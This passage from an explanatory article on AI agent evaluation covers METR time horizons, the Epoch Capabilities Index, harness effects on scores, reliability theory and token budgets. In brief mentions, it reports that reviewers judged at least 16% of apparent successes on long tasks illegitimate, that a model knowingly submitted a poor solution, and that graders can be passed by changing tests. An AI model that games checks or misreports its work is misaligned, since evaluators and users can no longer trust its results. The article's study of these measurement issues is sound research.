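A curve can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails often enough on long tasks. Version 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best models could solve most of its long ones. According to Metavert, METR estimated the 50% horizon of the best public models in February and March at about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours). METR also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours). When it published this figure in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

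False successes also matter more on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Because there are so few long tasks, errors of that size can easily change the estimated time horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that intervals this wide prevent the chart from showing whether one leading model is better than another, and calls for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days. METR had already written in a February 2026 progress report that it needed to add much longer tasks. The critique is only partly right about comparisons, because the models attempted the same tasks and a paired comparison would remove much of their shared uncertainty. It wouldn't make the individual horizon estimates more certain, since those depend on how the curve continues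 past the longest tasks.

METR has since extended the scale with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

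Results like these make it hard to summarise a model's ability as one length of time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, because they can easily check their progress as they go. A suite with many such tasks would give the same model a much longer time horizon than a suite of research decisions.

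### Horizons and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. It objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing much of its evidence from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, agents don't have to work with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. It also objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers.

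METR accepts the first objection and warns readers not to treat an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's daily work. In response to the second, it says that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. If every time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the times were off by a different factor for long tasks than for short ones. METR can't rule that out because it has human timings for so few of the long tasks.

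Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If each group is placed at the middle of its range, a logistic curve through the two figures crosses 50% at a little over 2 hours. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at that time was 12 hours. The horizons calculated from OpenAI's data are rough because each uses only two points, and OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates. The models compared also differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

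Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 50% horizons above did grow quickly, from about 50 minutes to more than 2 hours in seven months. METR's horizons are therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than of how long a task a company can safely give them today.

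### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Human time is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Item response theory, which education researchers use to analyse exams, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Its simplest form, called the Rasch model, is the formula from NIST's mixed model, in which the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties at the same time, by finding the values that best explain who solved what. A task counts as hard if even able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. METR's curve has nearly the same form, since it can be written as

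$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\log h - \beta\log t$$

Here the time a task takes a human sets its difficulty in advance, and doubling that time from 10 to 20 minutes adds exactly as much difficulty as doubling it from 10 to 20 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

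The correction makes little difference to the latest models, whose horizons are far above the flat region. But it weakens the case for extrapolation, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. So the familiar chart may be a good record of ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

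### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst can combine benchmarks even if nobody has timed humans on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method based on item response theory, which can compare models that have never been run on the same benchmark. In an invented example, model A scores 50% on benchmark X, model B scores 88% on X and 50% on a harder benchmark, Y, and model C scores 88% on Y but has not been run on X. The index can compare A with C because B has scores on both benchmarks.

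In log-odds, 50% is 0 and 88% is about 2. If we set A's ability to 0, then X has a difficulty of 0, B has an ability of 2, Y has a difficulty of 2 and C has an ability of 4. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on X and that A would score 12% on Y. As models outgrow old benchmarks, Epoch can add new ones without rebuilding the scale, as long as some models have results on both the old and new benchmarks.

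The units, however, have no everyday meaning. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty in the example would leave all the predictions unchanged. The method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability on every benchmark. If X tests programming and Y tests biology, C might do much worse on X than the formula predicts. The choice of results also affects what the index estimates. According to the news site AIGazine, Epoch now uses each model's best score across settings such as reasoning modes, so the index reflects best performance more than typical performance.

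The index and METR's horizons show the same broad trend. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures by testing which curves best predicted later results. It found strong evidence of one in three of them, including its own index and the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The main cause seemed to be models trained to reason before answering. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Comparing speeds this way assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

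An employer also can't tell from a model's high position on the index whether it is good enough for a particular job. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

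## How the harness changes the score, and how to compare models fairly

METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index describe models, but every result behind them came from a model working inside some harness. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real progress in models. The difference between two published scores may therefore be due more to the harnesses than to the models.

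### What each part of the harness does

The prompt can give the model information it needs to pass the grader. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the organisation's own harness, explains that the prompt tells the model not to change the tests because the grader uses the original ones. An agent that renames a function and updates the tests to match can write sound code and still fail. Wording now seems to matter less on simple question sets. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and with only 198 questions, those differences could have been chance.

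Instructions can also make a model perform worse. Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, have long prompts that tell the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because the model tends to tick off items and avoid reopening them.

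A model's tools determine what it can do and how easily. SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for mistakes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that these work better than ordinary shell commands. But in Brand and Denain's own tests, some models often called the tools incorrectly and failed the task as a result. Having too many tools can also hurt performance. The web company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%, according to a collection of cases by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

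Between requests, a model keeps only what the harness sends back to it. A long run can exceed the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, so the harness has to drop or shorten something. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this can affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises older parts of the conversation. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. However, compaction can leave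 out a detail that the model needs later.

When a command times out or the model breaks the required format, the harness can end the run, pass on the error message or try again. Retries usually raise the score. But a harness that does too much of this work hides the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable server. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then made the models do this work and replaced the grader, which had checked the format of the records but not their content. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. They would have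 tied if only the grader had changed.

Some harnesses make the agent check its work before it submits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a harness that does this and also lets the agent return to an earlier state after a mistake. It scored 1.5 to 9 points higher than a harness with neither feature, depending on the model. Without the checks, the agent sometimes accepted a change that fixed the reported bug but broke something else. The extra work nearly doubled the running time for one of the three models, so the checks could lower the score under a tight time limit. Other harnesses generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best. Their scores estimate best-of-n success, so they aren't comparable with scores from single attempts.

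Finally, the harness determines when a run ends and how unfinished work is scored. Codex normally has a user to talk to, and in METR's automated tests GPT-5 often ended its run by offering further help, such as saving the changes to the project's history, when nobody was there to accept. METR thinks that extra instructions not to give up early might have improved the results moderately. When an agent exceeds its token limit, Epoch AI makes it submit whatever it has, which can still pass the tests. Counting every such run as a failure would lower the score for the same work.

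### How far scores have moved

The table shows some of the larger published effects, each for a single model in two harnesses.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (developer's own) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
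| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (Standard) | 100% (Provider Adapter) |

The first four rows come from the public results that Zhang, Xu and colleagues gathered. Different teams with different budgets built these harnesses, so we can't tell from the figures which component made the difference. People are also more likely to publish a large effect than a small one. The SWE-bench Pro scores come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that such tools matter.

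The ARC-AGI-3 comparison is cleaner because one organisation ran both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, the two changes OpenAI had made in July. GPT-6.2 Astra also used the adapter when it reached 100% in November (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's figure, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

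The size of the harness effect also depends on reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of 36 points. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of about 80 points, which is more than twice as large.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, although a headline in The Next Web credited the harness alone: *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The harness added 37 points. But even without the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, it reached only 38.3%, though on the public games instead of the private set.

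Changing the harness can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, the airline customer-service test. Switching harnesses moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the order of the models. Because 0.267 is the largest of several differences, it probably overstates the typical effect, as maximums do when each comparison rests on few runs.

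### When the harness hardly mattered

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally complained that METR ignored Claude Code and Codex and so underestimated what AI could do, but withdrew the complaint after a reader pointed out that METR had tested both. METR normally uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

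METR then resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which favors neither harness. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own harness, looked slightly better for GPT-5, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon.

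METR's intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference between the harnesses, but these results make a very large one unlikely. A plausible reason is that all four harnesses are competently built, and none removes something as basic as the model's earlier reasoning. Some of the value of Claude Code and Codex also comes from features for working with people, which an automated test doesn't measure.

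METR's early measurements may show a different effect. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. If this difference is real, comparing the two models in only one of these harnesses would favour the model that does better in it.

### Three ways to compare models

The simplest design runs every model in the same harness. It estimates how well each model would perform in that harness, which is $A_{\text{sys}}$ from the earlier list with the same $h_0$ for every model. This design suits a company that has already built its software and only wants to choose a model for it. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that adjusting the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

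A shared harness can still give one model an advantage. Its editing tool may use a format that one model practised in training and another has rarely seen. Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others. The connection to the model can also bias the comparison. In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that leaving out provider-specific settings kept the comparison fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two sides disagreed about whether the official harness had used an older type of connection, without features that Claude's connection already offered. If it had, the same code would have given the two companies' models different amounts of memory.

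Epoch AI's current harness reduces this problem by providing two ways to edit files, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. This helps Anthropic's and OpenAI's models most. Models that learned a third format would still be at a disadvantage.

The second design gives each model the best harness available for it. This estimates $A_{\text{best}}$ for a stated class of harnesses, and it suits a safety institute, or a buyer who will use each developer's own product. Testers have to put the same effort into every model, or the comparison will partly measure how hard they worked on each. The final scores should come from tasks that weren't used to choose the harness. ARC Prize's adapter is a restricted version of this design that allows the memory features a provider offers for general use, but no tools written for the games.

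In the third design, a grid, testers run every model in every harness. Averaging each model's scores over the harnesses estimates $A_{\text{model}}$, and the separate scores show whether the ranking depends on the harness. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. A grid needs more runs, but they can be cheap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent about \$216 on the final runs of three models in three harnesses.

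The two invented models from the earlier table show how the choice of design can change which model comes out ahead. Model A wins by 20 points when both are tested only in the minimal harness, but model B wins by 15 when each is tested in its best harness. The grid shows that A has a narrow lead on average and that B is ahead only in the expert-tuned harness.

### Generalizability theory

Deciding how many harnesses a grid needs is similar to a problem that researchers in educational testing faced with essay exams. A student's mark depends on the student, the essay topic and the examiner, and some examiners favour certain students' styles. Researchers can use generalizability theory to split the variation in marks into parts due to each of these, then predict how much more reliable a ranking of students would become with more topics or more examiners.

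Hardy and colleagues apply this theory with models as the students, tasks as the topics and harnesses as the examiners. They write the log-odds of success as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + M + H + T + MH + MT + HT$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and $M$, $H$ and $T$ are the contributions of the model, the harness and the task. The term $MH$ is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than its general ability and the harness's general quality would predict. $MT$ and $HT$ do the same for models on tasks and harnesses on tasks. Each term has a variance, called a variance component, which the researchers estimate from the results. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_h$ harnesses, and every model attempting every combination, the reliability of a ranking of models is

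$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_h} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}{n_t\,n_h}}$$

The residual variance $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ covers whatever the other terms leave out, including luck within a run. On the log-odds scale, it is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the models' average scores over all similar tasks and harnesses. The formula for $R$ omits the variance of $H$ because a harness that raises every model by the same amount doesn't change their order. It includes the variance of $MH$, since this effect can make one model overtake another.

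Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-by-harness variance 0.5 and the model-by-task variance 1. With 100 tasks and one harness, the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033} = 0.65$$

Almost all of the error comes from the 0.5, which extra tasks can't reduce. Other designs compare as follows:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
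| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 33 | 3 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.84 |

An evaluator limited to about 100 runs per model would do much better to split them across three harnesses than to use one, even though this means testing a third as many tasks.

For someone choosing between complete systems, differences between harnesses are part of what the test should detect. They therefore move into the top of the fraction:

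$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2 + \sigma_{HT}^2 + \sigma_{\text{res}}^2}{n_t}}$$

If the harness variance in the example is 0.5 and the harness-by-task variance is 1, 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.97. A leaderboard can thus rank systems very well even if it ranks the models inside them only moderately well.

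Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real results. Their main data were 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. They counted each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models, depending on the benchmark. As mentioned earlier, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_h$ term in the formula. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

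They also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% interval for the first figure is wide, from 0.004 to 0.58, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, too few to show much about how harnesses vary. Most benchmarks paired a general harness with a specialised one, so more similar harnesses might agree better.

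Using several benchmarks also helps, since one benchmark may suit a model unusually well. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the predicted reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost over \$47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost roughly \$8,100 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

Reliability depends partly on how much the models differ, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is bad. If the models in the example were more alike, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, the reliability with the same 100 tasks and single harness would drop from 0.65 to 0.48.

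### Do harnesses matter more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They tested this with a grid on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed commands. The full one added the self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. The scores, in per cent, were:

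| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance in scores averaged 18.5 squared percentage points when the same model ran in different harnesses, and 2.4 when different models ran in the same harness. The first figure is 7.8 times the second, which seems to support the argument strongly.

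But the ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers put in the grid. They picked these three models because their coding scores on a public leaderboard were almost identical, between 44.6 and 45.4, and they built the harnesses to differ. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would raise the variance across models to about 77 and lower the ratio from 7.8 to 0.23. The models would then seem to matter about four times as much as the harnesses, even though the harnesses hadn't changed.

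Real data can also give the opposite result. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models of very different ability in two harnesses on the full SWE-bench Verified. At the recommended temperatures, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.36. Hardy and colleagues found in a pooled analysis that models were about as likely to vary more than harnesses as to vary less. However, they estimated an 84% probability that the harness had more influence than the model on which tasks an agent solved.

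Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 7.8 isn't universal, and they limit their claim to models of comparable ability. This limit explains much of the figure, since models chosen for their similar scores are bound to show little variance. Their argument is still useful to a team choosing among nearly equal models, because that team will probably gain more by improving its harness than by agonising over the choice. It would be poor advice for a team still using a much weaker model.

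The ratio also mixes two effects with different consequences. The grid's variance splits into 16.7 for the harnesses' general quality, 0.6 for the models' general ability and 1.8 for how well particular models and harnesses suit each other. Differences in harness quality mislead readers who compare scores from different harnesses, but they cancel out when all the models share one. In a shared harness, how well each model suits the harness (1.8) affects the ranking more than general ability does (0.6), so a ranking from one harness is weak evidence of which of these three models is best in general.

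The paper reports that a pair of models changed order between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons. In all six, the lead was 2.5 points or less in at least one of the harnesses, and two of the leads were half a point, or one pass in 200 runs. If runs varied as much as Bjarnason and colleagues usually saw, differences like these would have a standard error of about 3 points. The paper's repeated runs varied less, never differing by more than a point, but a different sample of 100 tasks could still easily reorder models this close.

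### What a harness disclosure should contain

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent's score should also publish a "Harness Card" describing the software that produced it. The table below adapts their list, with examples from Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified harness, the full harness in the grid above and METR's two general harnesses.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
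|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, and anything the harness adds during the run | Epoch AI publishes its prompt and reminds the model of its remaining tokens after each turn |
| Tools | Every tool, its format and its error messages | Epoch AI: a command line, an Anthropic-style editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool |
| Context | Size limit; what the harness keeps, summarises or deletes; whether it keeps private reasoning | Full harness: 32,000 tokens, summaries of older steps, and a search that retrieves the five most relevant |
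| Error recovery | Which errors lead to a retry, and how many times | Full harness: three attempts, with longer waits each time |
| Self-checking | What the harness checks before submission, and how many solutions it generates | Full harness: a check after each step, and no empty solutions |
| Stopping rule | Limits on steps, time and tokens, and what happens to unfinished work | Epoch AI: 2 million new tokens and 20 million reused ones, then the agent must submit |
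| Environment | Computer setup, internet access and permissions | Epoch AI: no internet, and no project history from after the bug report |
| Tasks | Any that the evaluator left out, and why | Epoch AI: 484 of 500, because 16 don't run reliably on its computers |
| Tuning | Which models and tasks the developers used to improve the harness | METR: no specific tuning for any family of models |
| Version | A version number and a list of changes | Epoch AI: 2.0.3, with dated notes |

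The harness version matters because a harness can improve while a model stays the same. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart. Otherwise, a reader could have mistaken the higher scores for a sudden advance in AI.

With two such cards, a reader can see that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much of the gap the harnesses caused. To find that out, evaluators need to run both models in at least one common harness, and preferably in both harnesses. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter so that readers can compare a new model with an old one under the same conditions.

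## How much computing to allow

Even with the model and the harness fixed, an agent's score depends on when the harness stops it. Evaluators limit the tokens, rounds of tool use, time or money spent on a run, because a stuck agent could otherwise continue for days at their expense. But an agent that was close to a solution when it reached the limit gets the same zero as one that had made no progress.

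### Unfinished runs

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by a small Qwen model to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. The third was still testing candidates when it reached the 4,096-token limit, so nobody knows whether it would have been right.

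Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know that such a patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live, and they call the observation censored. Jiang and colleagues treat unfinished runs in the same way, counting them separately from correct and wrong ones. Suppose that of 100 runs, 40 finish correctly within the budget, 10 finish wrongly and 50 are unfinished. The success rate within the budget is 40%. Among finished runs it is 80%, but these are the quick runs, which are probably on easier tasks. With no limit, the success rate could be anything from 40% to 90%.

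How to count the 50 depends on the estimand, as with server outages. The booking company will stop its agent at \$2 in live use, so it should report 40%. A safety institute concerned about attackers who can spend more should report "at least 40%", and neither should report 80%.

Sometimes runs have different limits, for instance because the evaluator raised the budget halfway through the project. The evaluator can then divide the budget into stretches and add up the successes expected in each:

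$$F(b) = \sum_{j:\; b_j \le b} U(b_{j-1})\, h_j$$

Here $F(b)$ is the chance of finishing correctly within budget $b$, $U(b_{j-1})$ is the chance that a run is still going when stretch $j$ begins, and $h_j$ is the share of such runs that finish correctly during the stretch. Suppose 30 of 100 runs have succeeded by 1 million tokens, 10 have failed and 60 are unfinished. The limit stops 40 of the unfinished runs, and 5 of the 20 that continue succeed by 5 million tokens. The estimate for 5 million is $30\% + 60\% \times 25\% = 45\%$, whereas counting successes gives 35%. The method assumes that the 40 stopped runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 20.

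### Why long tasks run out first

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, this minimum grows roughly as $t^{a}$, where $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person and $a$ is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

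Suppose that an hour-long task needs at least 1 million tokens and that $a$ is 1. A limit of 2.5 million tokens then leaves enough for shorter tasks but makes any task longer than 2.5 hours impossible. An evaluator might conclude that the agent can't handle long tasks, when the limit alone would have made it fail them. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

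Estimates of the exponent vary. *Think Fast* (2026) found that a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, an exponent of nearly 1.2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles, counting only those it solved at least half the time. AISI's illustration, in which a minute-long task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, implies an exponent of about 1.7. Token limits may also distort these estimates, because a task that needs more tokens than the limit is never solved and so is left out.

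Individual tasks can be far from the trend. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's cyber tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens each, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

### What AISI found when it raised the limits

AISI first reported the effect in March 2026, after tests with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved, and newer models gained more than older ones.

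In the technical paper that followed in June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple harness with compaction and had ten runs per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the largest one tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget between the two.

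| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
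| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. The benchmark seems to gain very little only because the usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. AISI's July post reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens, most of which lies below the top of the usual range. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks.

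The harness in these tests also let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct, even if the model had no way to identify the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

In July AISI applied the same idea to time horizons. It estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. In February AISI had estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper than that would double it every 2.9 months.

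The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data. In May the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It keeps the low limit for tracking progress so that it can compare old and new models on the same terms, and accepts that the resulting horizons are too short.

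### Where extra tokens don't help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model can't check its medical advice this way in a test, because it can't find out whether the patient recovered.

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small models on 60 competition mathematics problems, and their accuracy declined after about 12,000 tokens. Both models are from 2025 and far behind current ones, which may peak at a different number of tokens.

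AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A few runs per task can't distinguish a real decline from bad luck. As of July, AISI had not yet published the paper with the details.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can allow one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million. If the task needs 2 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail. If it needs only 100,000 and the agent often starts with a bad idea, ten fresh starts are better. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at equal total cost, counting the ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded:

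| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
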